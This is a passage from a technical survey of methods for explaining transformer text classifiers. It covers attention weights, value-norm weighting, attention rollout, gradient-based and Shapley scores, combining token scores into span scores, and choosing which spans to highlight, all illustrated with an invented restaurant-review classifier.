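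Clark and colleagues suggest that separators receive so much attention because a head gives its weight to them when its function does not apply to the current token. For example, the head that links direct objects to verbs mostly gives its weight to a separator when the current token is not a noun. Clark and colleagues doubt that separators receive this attention because they store a summary of the text, since heads updating a separator give more than 90% of their weight to separators and so collect little from the words.

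They tested this idea with gradients, which measure how fast the error on BERT's training task of filling in hidden words changes with each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for separators were very small, so giving separators more or less weight made little difference to the error. This supports the idea for separators in BERT before fine-tuning, but a fine-tuned classifier could still store useful information at a full stop.

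Fine-tuning did not remove the pattern in the models that Kovaleva and colleagues studied. Some heads gave more weight than before to nouns, direct objects or negation words, but these weights were negligible compared with those on the classification token and separators.

A simple remedy is to leave such tokens out of the display. In the restaurant review, dropping the full stop and rescaling the other weights would give "Slow" and "superb" 0.29 each. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) objects that if attention to special tokens does matter when the model runs, weights between ordinary words are not a sound basis for conclusions. It would be better to check whether the full stop contributes anything before hiding it.

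### Weighting by the length of the value vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, show how BERT can give a separator a large weight and still take little from it. They write the output of a head for token i as a sum of weighted vectors:

y_i = sum over j of α_{i,j} f(x_j), with f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

Here α_{i,j} is the attention weight, x_j is the representation of token j, W_V and b_V produce its value vector, and W_O converts that vector into the form the head outputs. A token with a large weight adds almost nothing if f(x_j) is very short. They therefore propose the length of the whole term as the score:

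score of j = ‖α_{i,j} f(x_j)‖ = α_{i,j} ‖f(x_j)‖

In BERT, attention weights and vector lengths partly offset each other on the tokens that cause trouble. Their rank correlation was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for classification tokens and −0.25 for full stops and commas, but only −0.06 for other tokens. After multiplying weight by length, the contributions of separators, classification tokens and punctuation were generally small. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector length. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06, so the weights alone would not show that common words contribute less. These measurements come from BERT before fine-tuning, and a classifier could behave differently.

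In the invented classifier a value is a single number, so its length is its absolute value, and the scores become 0.4, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3. The full stop falls from first place to a tie with "food". "Slow" comes second, but its score lacks the minus sign that would show it to be a complaint. When values are real vectors, a long one may also point in a direction that later layers do not use, and two long ones may cancel out. The score measures how much a token adds to the head's output, which may differ from how much it changes the label.

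### Attention rollout

Attention rollout deals with mixing by tracing the weights back through the layers to the input tokens. Abnar and Zuidema average the heads in each layer to get one matrix W, with a row for each query. They represent the residual connection by the identity matrix I, in which each token gives all its weight to itself, and multiply the layers together:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

rollout = A_L × … × A_2 × A_1

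The scores are the classification token's row of the product. Each score sums over every path through the layers from the classification token to one input token, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it.

Chen and colleagues print the formula with the first layer's matrix on the left, although their rows also stand for queries. Taken literally, that formula multiplies the matrices in the wrong order, which can change the scores.

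This calculation alone assumes that the invented classifier built its representations with one transformer layer, where the full stop divides its attention equally between "superb" and "food" and every other token attends only to itself. Adding the residual connection changes the full stop's row to 0.5 for itself and 0.25 for each of the two words. The final attention layer has no residual connection, so its weights don't change. Rollout then passes half of the full stop's 0.3 to the two words. The resulting scores are 0.275 for "superb", 0.2 for "Slow", 0.175 for "food", 0.15 for the full stop and 0.1 each for "service" and "but". "Superb" now ranks first, but "Slow" still looks like a reason for the positive label.

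On the verb task, rollout from the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effects of replacing tokens, compared with 0.29 for raw weights. Abnar and Zuidema also tried attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates how much could flow from the classification token to each input token. Its correlation was 0.70, and it agreed with input gradients slightly better than rollout did. Attention flow is much slower on long texts, since doubling the number of tokens multiplies its computing time by about 16, compared with 4 for rollout.

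The improvement almost disappeared on a more typical classifier. On 100 sentences from a sentiment dataset, with a smaller variant of BERT, the rank correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. This gives little reason to trust rollout for sentiment, though it does not prove rollout wrong, because gradients are an imperfect standard. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also criticises the evaluation for comparing rollout and flow only with raw attention.

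Rollout rests on the strong assumptions that every head in a layer counts equally and that the residual connection always supplies half of the result. The second assumption is doubtful because Kobayashi and colleagues found that separators have short vectors, so a head that attends mainly to a separator adds very little to the residual connection. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, and does not claim that it tracks the exact changes in the model's representations.

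### Attention times its gradient

A gradient can supply the class and the sign that attention weights lack. Chen and colleagues multiply each weight in the classification token's last-layer row by the slope of the predicted class's logit z with respect to that weight:

score of token i = A_{c,i} × ∂z/∂A_{c,i}

In the invented classifier, the logit is the sum of each weight times its token's value, so the logit's slope with respect to a weight is that token's value. The scores are therefore the weight-times-value products from the start of this section, −0.4, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3. In a transformer, the slope reflects everything the later layers do with the head's output, at least for small changes.

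Grad-SAM, a method by Barkan and colleagues, applies the same idea to every layer and head. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, write it as:

M = average over all layers and heads of A × max(G, 0)

G contains the slopes of the class's logit with respect to the attention weights in A, and the multiplication is entry by entry. Replacing negative slopes with zero keeps only the evidence for the class. On the restaurant review, "Slow" would score 0, the same as "but", so a reader could not tell the complaint from a neutral word. The scores would also add up to 1.4 instead of the logit of 1.0.

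The result also depends on whether the slope is taken before or after the softmax, which makes the weights add up to 1. Ghaeini and colleagues use the absolute slope with respect to the raw similarity score before the softmax. In their three examples, the resulting maps differed clearly even though the attention maps did not. In the contradiction example, the pair "is playing" and "taking a nap" stood out.

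In the invented classifier, the slopes before the softmax are the first numbers in the gradient vectors already computed for gradient saliency. The results for all these scores are:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of weighted value | Weight × gradient | Weight × positive gradient | Gradient before softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.6 |
| service | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
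| but | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| superb | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| food | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| . | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The full stop scores 0.3 by weight × gradient but 0 by the gradient before the softmax. It contributes 0.3 to the logit, but shifting attention towards it would leave the logit unchanged, as deleting it did. The gradient after the softmax does not show this because it is calculated as if each weight could change alone. The gradient before the softmax therefore suits questions about redirecting attention, while weight × gradient suits questions about how much each token contributed. If absolute values were used, as in Ghaeini and colleagues' work, "Slow" and "superb" would tie at 0.6.

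### Shapley values and other combinations

Eggen and colleagues use Shapley values to turn the matrix M into token scores. A Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, is a player's average contribution to the group over all the orders in which players could join. Here the tokens are the players, and the scores depend on how one defines the worth of a group of tokens.

Their simplest definition sums the group's entries in the classification token's row of M. Each token then contributes the same amount regardless of when it joins the group, so the Shapley calculation returns the original entries, as they acknowledge. In deletion tests on BERT classifiers, these scores beat both raw attention and Grad-SAM. Since the Shapley step changes nothing, the advantage over Grad-SAM must come from using only the classification token's row, whereas Grad-SAM sums all the rows.

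Another definition adds up the attention entries between every pair of tokens in the group, in both directions. The Shapley values then split each pair's total equally between its two tokens, apart from a correction for each token's attention to itself. A variant uses only the larger of the two entries for each pair. That entry is also a fixed number, so the same equal split applies and sampling is unnecessary. Eggen and colleagues state, however, that this variant has no simple formula, and they estimate it for longer texts by sampling groups of tokens.

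*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* combines gradients with a method for tracing attention through layers. The method gives each head a relevance score by passing the class's output backwards through the network according to fixed rules. It then combines these scores with gradients, removes negative contributions and accumulates the result across the layers. The resulting explanation is specific to a class and accounts for earlier layers, but it omits evidence against the class.

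Huang and Chan bring the value vectors back in for decoder models. For the last position in each layer, their method Grad-ELLM computes:

score of token i = max(0, λ_i × (w · v_i))

Here v_i is the token's value vector, w is the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the attention output, and λ_i is a measure of attention. If λ_i were the ordinary attention weight, the restaurant review would get scores of 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3, the same as with weight × positive gradient.

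However, softmax often concentrates nearly all the weight on a few tokens, so they replace the ordinary weights with the raw similarity scores, rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. On the review, λ would be 0.63 for "Slow" and "superb", 1 for the full stop and 0 for the other three tokens. "Superb" would then score 2.52 and the full stop 1.0, but "food" would drop to 0 despite supplying 0.3 of the logit. The token with the lowest similarity always scores 0, however much its value contributes.

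## Combining token scores into span scores

Turning token scores into a score for a span such as "superb food" usually takes two steps. The first combines the scores of word pieces into word scores, and the second combines word scores into a span score. Each step needs a rule, such as a sum, mean or maximum, and changing the rule can change which span ranks first, even with the same token scores.

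### From pieces to words

The invented classifier reads whole words, but most transformers split rarer words into several tokens. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, notes that this often happens to specialised terms, such as the blood pressure reading "68/40". Suppose a model split "superb" into "super" and "b", and divided its attention weight of 0.2 equally between them. The sum would still be 0.2, but the mean and the maximum would both be 0.1, the same as the weight of "but", so "superb" would drop in the ranking only because it was split.

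Papers combine token scores in different ways. Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, scores tokens with SHAP, which estimates each token's Shapley value by hiding different sets of tokens. Ghosh then sums the scores of a word's pieces because this preserves the additive property of Shapley values. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides every internal representation of a transformer into one component per input token, so that the token scores add up to the logit. The sum of the scores of a word's pieces is then the word's contribution to the logit.

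Mihaila takes the maximum, aiming to make comparisons with human-marked words independent of how the model splits them. The maximum doesn't grow with the number of pieces, but it falls when a split divides a word's score, as with "superb". It can also have the wrong sign. If "unpleasant" were split into "un" with a score of −1.0 and "pleasant" with 0.4, the sum would be −0.6 but the maximum would be 0.4.

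Averaging causes a further problem when it is used both to combine pieces into words and to combine words into spans. If "superb" is split into two pieces, "superb food" has three tokens. If each token has a weight of 0.1, their mean is 0.1, but summing the pieces first and then averaging the two words gives 0.15. Summing pieces into words is therefore the safer first step for attention weights and additive scores, whatever rule comes next.

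### What the combined score means

The second step gives these results for the restaurant review:

| Token score | Rule | Slow service | but | superb food | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | Sum | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Attention weight | Mean | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Attention weight | Maximum | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Gradient norm | Sum | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
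| Gradient norm | Mean | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Gradient norm | Maximum | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Gradient × input | Sum | −0.82 | 0 | 1.52 | 0.30 |
| Gradient × input | Mean | −0.41 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Gradient × input | Maximum | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 0.30 |
| Gradient × input | Sum of absolute values | 0.82 | 0 | 1.52 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | Sum | −0.57 | 0 | 1.34 | 0.23 |

Summing a span's attention weights gives its share of all the attention. "Slow service", "superb food" and the full stop each receive 30%, so the sum does not distinguish the praise from the complaint or the punctuation. The mean gives the average share per token, which is highest for the full stop. Attention rollout also gives shares that add up to 1, so its sums have a similar meaning, but they differ across the three spans, with 0.45 for "superb food", 0.30 for "Slow service" and 0.15 for the full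 stop.

For gradient × input, the sum of a span's token scores is a first-order estimate of how much the logit would fall if all the embeddings in the span shrank to zero together. Summing introduces no further approximation, because first-order estimates of separate changes add up, but the estimate ignores any effect that depends on two tokens changing at once.

Summing the integrated gradients of a span's tokens gives the span's share of the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the baseline. The four spans cover the whole review, and their scores add up to the logit of 1.0. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) rely on this property, and on the common assumption that features act independently, when they sum SHAP scores and integrated gradients into sentence scores. Averaging the token scores loses this property, because the span averages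 generally don't add up to the difference in outputs.

Gradient norms have no total that a span score must preserve. Their sum is the fastest rate at which the logit can change when every embedding in the span moves the same small distance, each in its own best direction. If the combined move has a fixed Euclidean length instead, the fastest rate is the square root of the sum of the squared norms. This second score is 0.65 for "Slow service", 0.67 for "superb food" and 0.30 for the full stop. Both scores measure sensitivity, so neither shows that "Slow service" is a complaint.

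The maximum shows only that the span contains a token with that score. It can be badly misleading for signed scores. For example, the maximum for "Slow service" is 0, the score for "service", so the −0.82 for "Slow" is lost. Taking the score with the largest absolute value and keeping its sign would avoid this.

### Length

Summing token scores favors long spans. When no score is negative, adding a token can never lower the sum, so the whole text always has the highest total. Seven neutral tokens with a gradient norm of 0.14 each would add up to 0.98, more than the 0.86 for "superb food". Taking the mean instead favors short spans. No span can have a higher mean than its highest-scoring token, so a search over spans of every length would always return a single token or a span that ties with one.

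A compromise for attention is to subtract from a span's total weight the weight it would receive if attention were spread evenly. With six tokens, each token's even share is 0.17, so "slow service" and "superb food" score −0.03 each and the full stop scores 0.13. Spans no longer score higher just for being longer, but the full stop still scores highest.

In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) put 10, 50 or 100 worked examples in a prompt, followed by a question, and looked for the one example that revealed the rule needed for the answer. They treated each example as a span and summed its token scores, so length could affect the result. Summed gradient norms frequently did better than summed integrated gradients or attention weights, although no method worked reliably across all the tasks and models.

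In one of Ye and colleagues' tasks, most examples fit both "add two letters" and "double the letters". The rules agree only when the input has two letters, so all the ambiguous examples have the same length and the decisive example is always longer or shorter. If three letters become five, a summed norm may rank that example first just because it has more tokens. This is less of a concern in the other tasks, which mostly use templates of similar length. Ye and colleagues also ran a version that uses the maximum instead of the sum.

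### Opposite signs

Signed scores can cancel when a span contains evidence on both sides. The gradient × input scores for "Slow service but superb food" add up to 0.70, because the −0.82 from "Slow" offsets more than half of the 1.52 from "superb food". This total is correct as an estimate of the clause's net contribution, but it understates how much relevant material the clause contains. A clause with equally strong praise and criticism would score 0, the same as the word "but".

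Summing absolute values gives the clause 2.33 and avoids the cancellation. But the scores for the whole review then add up to 2.63 instead of the logit of 1.0, and "Slow service" looks like support for the positive label. Reporting the two totals separately, 1.52 for and 0.82 against, keeps all the information. The order of the steps also needs stating. In the "unpleasant" example, taking absolute values before the sum gives 1.4, and taking them afterwards gives 0.6.

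Some methods set negative scores to zero. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* averages token scores into sentence scores, then traces influence by multiplying scores along a chain of generated sentences. Negative scores would make the products switch sign and cancel, so the method sets them to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

The paper tests these choices by removing sentences from the prompt in order of their score and measuring the area under the probability curve, where lower is better. For one scoring method on an 8-billion-parameter model, the area was 0.186 with rescaling and negative scores removed, 0.212 with only the negative scores removed, and 0.214 with neither step. Nearly all the benefit in that test came from the rescaling. Results on a larger model were mixed. The problem arises from multiplying scores along a chain, so it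 is not a reason to discard negative scores when adding up the scores of words in a phrase.

### Where a span begins and ends

The simplest spans are n-grams, or runs of n adjacent tokens. Of the review's five two-token spans, summed attention ranks "food ." first with 0.40, while summed gradient × input still ranks "superb food" first. N-grams require no language tools, but many cross phrase boundaries, and they overlap, so most tokens count toward more than one span's score. Allowing every length gives 21 spans for six tokens and 20,100 for 200 tokens.

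A syntactic chunker divides a sentence into short, non-overlapping phrases. In "Slow service but superb food.", it would find "Slow service" and "superb food" and leave out "but" and the full stop. A full parser produces constituents, which are phrases nested inside larger phrases, so "superb food" is also part of "Slow service but superb food". The scores of nested constituents are not competing shares, because the larger constituent's total already includes the smaller one's. *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) uses constituents from a dataset of film reviews in which people labelled the sentiment of each sentence and every phrase in it.

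Syntactic units are easier to read than arbitrary n-grams, and using them may affect how often different methods agree on the most important span. But a classifier may not rely on syntactic phrases. If a model relied on the pattern "food .", for example, spans produced by a chunker could not show it.

Sentences are a common choice of span for longer texts. Zafar and colleagues suggest finding them with standard software such as spaCy, and the attribution-graph method splits the text at line breaks before using a similar tool. Sentence spans don't help with the restaurant review because it is a single sentence, which would receive the full logit of 1.0, and the explanation would highlight the whole review.

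### Scoring a phrase as a unit

Some methods score the phrase as a single unit instead of combining token scores. Zafar and colleagues do this with SHAP by hiding whole sentences rather than individual tokens. A text of eight sentences has only 256 possible sets of sentences, so SHAP can try them all, whereas 200 tokens have far too many possible sets to try. A simpler version is to remove the whole phrase and measure the change in the model's output, as Ye and colleagues do for their examples when they test deletion.

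Scoring a phrase directly can give a different result from summing its token scores, even with Shapley values. Consider a classifier that outputs 1 if a text contains "not", "worth" and "it", and 0 otherwise. Each of these tokens has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the sum for "worth it" is 2/3. If "worth it" is treated as a single unit, there are two equally necessary units, and each gets 1/2. Summing gives "worth it" more credit than "not" because the phrase has more tokens.

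In the method from Hong and colleagues, a phrase's share of the logit similarly depends on whether the method divides the text into tokens or phrases. A transformer's neurons respond to combinations of tokens, and the method uses a softmax to divide each neuron's output among the components of the text. Treating "superb food" as one component instead of two changes that division, although the token scores still add up exactly to the logit.

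*Beyond Word Importance* introduced contextual decomposition, which scores a phrase inside an LSTM. It splits each internal vector h into two parts:

h = β + γ

Here β is the part due to the phrase and γ is everything else. At the input, tokens outside the phrase contribute only to γ. The method carries both parts through the network, and the output weights W turn them into two parts of the logit, Wβ and Wγ. The phrase's score is Wβ.

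The network's nonlinear functions make this split difficult because the effect of β, the phrase's part, depends on γ, the rest. Suppose a function replaces negative numbers with zero, β is 2 and γ is −3. The sum is −1, so the output is 0, and there is no single correct way to divide it between the two parts. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) describes later work that applies the function to β alone. The phrase's part would then be 2, leaving −2 for the rest.

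That later work also adapted contextual decomposition to find the phrases. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes how agglomerative contextual decomposition starts from single words and repeatedly merges adjacent groups, using a queue ordered by their scores. This produces a hierarchy from words through phrases to the full sentence.

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) presents HEDGE, which uses interactions between parts of the text to build the hierarchy in the other direction. It starts with the whole text and repeatedly chooses which segment to divide and where to cut it. HEDGE treats the model as a black box, so it also works for BERT and other models that are not LSTMs. An earlier approach searched exhaustively for interactions between any features, which required much more computation.

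*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* lists two requirements that researchers have proposed for phrase scores:

- Non-additivity: a phrase's score should not simply be the sum of its words' scores.
- Context independence: a phrase's score should not depend on the words around it.

*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* points out that contextual decomposition fails the second requirement because words outside the phrase still affect how the method divides the nonlinear functions. The paper proposes two algorithms that meet both requirements.

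A context-independent score suits questions about a phrase's general effect on the classifier, but a local explanation should report the phrase's contribution to a particular decision. If the review consisted only of "superb food", the invented classifier's logit would be 3.67, which is closer to the phrase's general effect. In the actual review, the phrase contributes 1.1, the sum of its weight × value products, because other tokens receive 70% of the attention.

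### Negation and other interactions

Negation shows why token scores are not enough. Suppose a classifier gives "good" a logit of 2, "not" a logit of −0.5, "not good" a logit of −2, and empty text a logit of 0. The Shapley values for "not good" are −2.25 for "not" and 0.25 for "good". Their sum, −2, equals the phrase's total effect.

Suppose a second classifier adds −2.25 to the logit when the input contains "not" and 0.25 when it contains "good". It produces the same Shapley values for "not good", but it has no negation mechanism and would give "good" on its own a logit of only 0.25. No rule for combining the token scores can distinguish the two classifiers, because the scores are identical.

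Separating them requires a score for the phrase and for each of its parts:

interaction = score of "not good" − score of "not" − score of "good"

For the first classifier this is −2 + 0.5 − 2 = −3.5, and for the second it is 0. *Beyond Word Importance* applies the formula to contextual decomposition scores for phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". The interactions clearly separated negations that made a phrase positive from those that made it negative. They were also among the most extreme compared with those for short phrases in general. This is good evidence that the LSTM had learned to handle negation, which its word scores alone could not show.

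Huang and Chan's method marked the phrases "very little positive" and, in a positive review, "never boring". But it scores each token separately, so a reader sees a phrase only because adjacent tokens all happen to rank in the top 10%. The scores don't show that "never" reverses "boring". Mihaila acknowledges that token scores have the same limitation with expressions such as "not bad" and "over the moon".

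The Shapley interaction index extends the formula to longer texts. It measures how much the joint effect of two units differs from the sum of their separate effects, averaged over different sets of the other units. The units can be words or whole spans, so the index could measure the interaction between "Slow service" and "superb food". Delaunay interprets a positive value as two cues that work together and a negative value as two cues that duplicate each other. But a negative value can also mean that one word reverses another, as in "not good", so interpreting it requires checking the phrase itself.

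Interaction scores also depend on whether they are computed from log-odds or probabilities. Delaunay gave models rules under which any one of several code words was enough to trigger a label. Interactions computed from log-odds recovered the correct relationship in 89% to 100% of cases, compared with 57% to 82% for those computed from probabilities. Probabilities did worse because of saturation, as a single code word can bring the probability close to 1.

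### Whether larger units are more reliable

Larger units might produce steadier explanations because small errors in the token scores could average out. Zafar and colleagues tested this by training two copies of a classifier that differed only in their random starting values. On film reviews classified by BERT, the top 25% of sentences overlapped more between the two copies than the top 25% of tokens did. People also labelled texts more accurately when they saw highlighted sentences instead of highlighted words, and took no longer.

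They also compared a trained model with a partly randomised one, whose explanations should be different. In almost half of the cases, the two models' top sentences had none in common. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, because with so few sentences it often happens by chance. In a text of eight sentences, the top 25% is two sentences, and two random pairs have no sentence in common 54% of the time. With hundreds of tokens, no overlap at all would be extremely unlikely by chance. However, the small number of sentences does not explain the higher agreement between the two trained copies.

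*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) found no such benefit from combining scores. The researchers trained nine copies of a speech model for each task and measured how much the copies' top 20% of scores overlapped. Audio has thousands of values per second, so they summed scores within 20-millisecond frames and averaged them within words. On tasks that depend on particular words, such as recognising a spoken command, agreement never exceeded 0.6 at any level.

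Removing whole words from the audio and measuring the effect gave much higher agreement on those tasks, but computing noisy scores for smaller units and then combining them did not help. Choosing the larger unit first helped only methods that remove parts of the input, and it did not help with identifying the speaker or the speaker's gender, where the evidence is spread over the whole recording. Text has far fewer units than audio and less redundancy between neighbours, so summing token gradients may work better for text. Still, these results give reason to doubt that a sum or mean will remove the noise.

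Scoring whole words or subword tokens seems to make little difference. Delaunay explained 100 decisions by a small language model that returns probabilities instead of text, once using words and once using subwords. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the highest-scoring units are removed. For the four methods tested, it differed by at most 0.02 between words and subwords. Sufficiency, the fall when only those units are kept, was usually worse for subwords, by up to 0.037. Random rankings scored 0.02 to 0.05 higher on comprehensiveness with subwords, so every method's advantage over chance was a little smaller than with words.

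Delaunay concludes that using words as units does not reduce faithfulness. However, all four methods remove parts of the text, and the word scores came from removing whole words rather than adding up the scores of their pieces. The audit therefore supports using words as units, but it did not test sums of gradients or attention weights.

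## Choosing which spans to show

Once every token or span has a score, someone still has to decide how much of the text to highlight and whether the highlighted tokens must be contiguous. Turning scores into a highlight discards information. For example, a highlight on "superb food" doesn't show that gradient × input gave "superb" four times the score of "food".

### Top-k and contiguous selection

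Top-k selection highlights the k highest-scoring tokens, wherever they are in the text. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes it as the most common rule. Contiguous selection highlights the run of k adjacent tokens with the highest total score. In a text of n tokens, it compares n − k + 1 runs. The sum and the mean rank these runs identically because they all have the same length.

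The two rules give these highlights for the restaurant review:

| Tokens shown | Top-k, attention | Top-k, gradient norm | Contiguous, attention | Contiguous, gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | full stop, and "Slow" or "superb" | "Slow", "superb" | "food ." | "superb food" |
| 3 | "Slow", "superb", full stop | "Slow", "superb", full stop | "superb food ." | "superb food ." |
| 4 | the same three and any other token | "Slow", "superb", "food", full stop | "but superb food ." | "Slow service but superb" |

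For spans of two adjacent tokens, attention selects "food ." with a total of 0.4, and the gradient norm selects "superb food" with 0.86. For three tokens, both select "superb food .", and for four they differ again. Comparing two methods at a single length can therefore make them look more alike or more different than they are. If we instead use top-k selection to show the two tokens with the most attention, the full stop ranks first and "Slow" and "superb" tie for second, so an arbitrary tie-break decides whether readers see the complaint or the praise.

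Contiguous selection is easier to read, but it can show only one stretch of text and may include filler words to reach a strong token. One alternative is to divide the text into phrases or sentences beforehand and highlight the best of them, wherever they stand. Another is to discourage gaps without forbidding them. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, describe such a penalty, adapted from a 2016 method by Lei and colleagues that trains a selector and a classifier together:

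penalty = λ₁ · max(0, |z|/L − d) + λ₂ · [sum over t of |z_t − z_{t−1}|] / (L − 1)

Here z_t is 1 if the selector keeps token t and 0 otherwise, |z| is the number of tokens kept, and L is the length of the text. The selector can keep a share d of the text without a length penalty, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two terms. The second term counts the switches between kept and dropped tokens. On the restaurant review, that count divided by 5 is 0.6 for "Slow" and "superb", 0.4 for "superb food" and 0.2 for "food .", which has only one switch because it ends the text. Jain and colleagues found that the method needed an extensive search over λ₁ and λ₂ and tended to keep either the whole text or nothing.

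### How much of the text to highlight

*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) lists earlier studies that highlighted from 1 to 11 tokens per text. A fixed number is simple, but it highlights as many tokens in a six-token review as in a 200-token one. A fixed share adjusts for length. Huang and Chan, for example, mark the top 10% of tokens and leave out the scores to make the display readable. In a 200-token review, 10% is 20 tokens. In the six-token restaurant review it is 0.6, which has to be rounded up to one.

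A natural way to set the share is to copy the length of the highlights people make. Where such highlights existed, Jain and colleagues used their average length, rounded to the nearest 10%, and otherwise they used 20%. But highlight length can vary even within one dataset. In a dataset of long film reviews, people had marked 9% of the average training review and 31% of the average test review. The experiments used 30%, or about 240 tokens of an average test review, so a "contiguous span" was closer to several paragraphs than to a phrase.

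A score threshold lets the number of selected tokens vary, but scores from texts of different lengths are hard to compare. If attention is spread evenly, for example, each token gets a weight of 0.17 in a six-token text but 0.005 in a 200-token one. Scores tend to shrink as sentences get longer, so Kamp and colleagues object to a study that counted every token scoring above 0.1 as important.

Jain and colleagues also tried sharing one budget of tokens across a whole dataset, so that texts with higher scores got longer highlights. They trained a classifier on the highlights and conclude that its F1 score was not significantly different from the score with a fixed share of tokens per text. For contiguous spans, however, their tests show that the shared budget significantly lowered F1 in five of ten comparisons, with the largest drop, 0.043, on a news dataset. Since attention weights are higher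 in short texts, a shared budget may give those texts too many tokens.

A classifier can also learn how long the span should be. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained HardKuma, a model that learns which tokens to keep while it learns the labels. It kept 57% of the average text in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a dataset of single sentences from film reviews, but only 2% of the much longer IMDb film reviews. On SST, the share had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across five training runs, so the learned length depended heavily on the random starting values. A version trained on Yelp reviews kept about 11 tokens both on Yelp and on the longer IMDb reviews, which suggests it had learned a number of tokens rather than a share of the text.

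The purpose of an explanation sometimes limits its length. In the United States, lenders that refuse a loan must list the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine a bank's proposed procedure for choosing these reasons. The procedure compares only notices that list the same number of reasons.

### A length that follows the scores

Kamp and colleagues choose k separately for each text and each method by counting peaks in the scores. A token is a peak if its score is higher than both its neighbours' scores and the average for the text. The idea comes from methods for detecting events in a time series.

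Suppose a token at either end of the text counts as a peak if it scores above both its only neighbour and the average. In the restaurant review, attention then has three peaks: "Slow", "superb" and the full stop. The gradient norm has two, "Slow" and "superb", because the full stop's score of 0.30 is below the average of 0.35. Gradient × input has only one, "superb". The length therefore depends on the scoring method as well as the text.

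Kamp and colleagues tested the rule with DistilBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral. People had marked the words that justified each label, four tokens on average. The average number of peaks was 4.5 for a version of SHAP that hides groups of tokens and 7.3 for a version of integrated gradients.

The rule made different methods' highlights more alike, especially for gradient × input, but the gain depended on the fixed length used for comparison. On the paper's agreement scale, which runs from 0.5 to 1 for two methods, gradient × input gained 0.10 over one-token highlights and 0.02 over four-token highlights. There was no gain over fixed lengths above five tokens. Some of the improvement may come from length alone, because longer selections from the same text overlap more by chance.

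By definition, two adjacent tokens also cannot both be peaks, so the rule selects single tokens rather than spans. If "superb" is a peak, for example, "food" cannot be one. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to group words into phrases, and propose combining peaks with linguistic information. A simple version would highlight the phrase around each peak. In the restaurant review, this would highlight "superb food" for gradient × input, and "Slow service", "superb food" and the full stop for attention.

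### FRESH: a second model trained on the highlights

Jain and colleagues took a different approach to faithfulness. Instead of asking whether a highlight explains an existing classifier, they built a new classifier that reads nothing but the highlight. Their method, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency Thresholding), has three steps:

1. Train a scoring model on the full texts and compute its token scores, for example with attention or gradients.
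2. Select a highlight from each text, using top-k or contiguous selection.
3. Train a final classifier on the highlights alone, and use it to make the predictions.

Both models were from the BERT family. The attention scores were the classification token's weights in the second-to-last layer, averaged over heads and summed over the pieces of each word. The results below are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 scores of the classes:

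| Dataset | Share kept | Full text | Attention, contiguous | Gradients, contiguous | Attention, top-k | Gradients, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment of single sentences) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| AG News (news topics) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Evidence Inference (results of medical trials) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Movies (sentiment of long reviews) | 30% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
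| MultiRC (whether an answer about a passage is true) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

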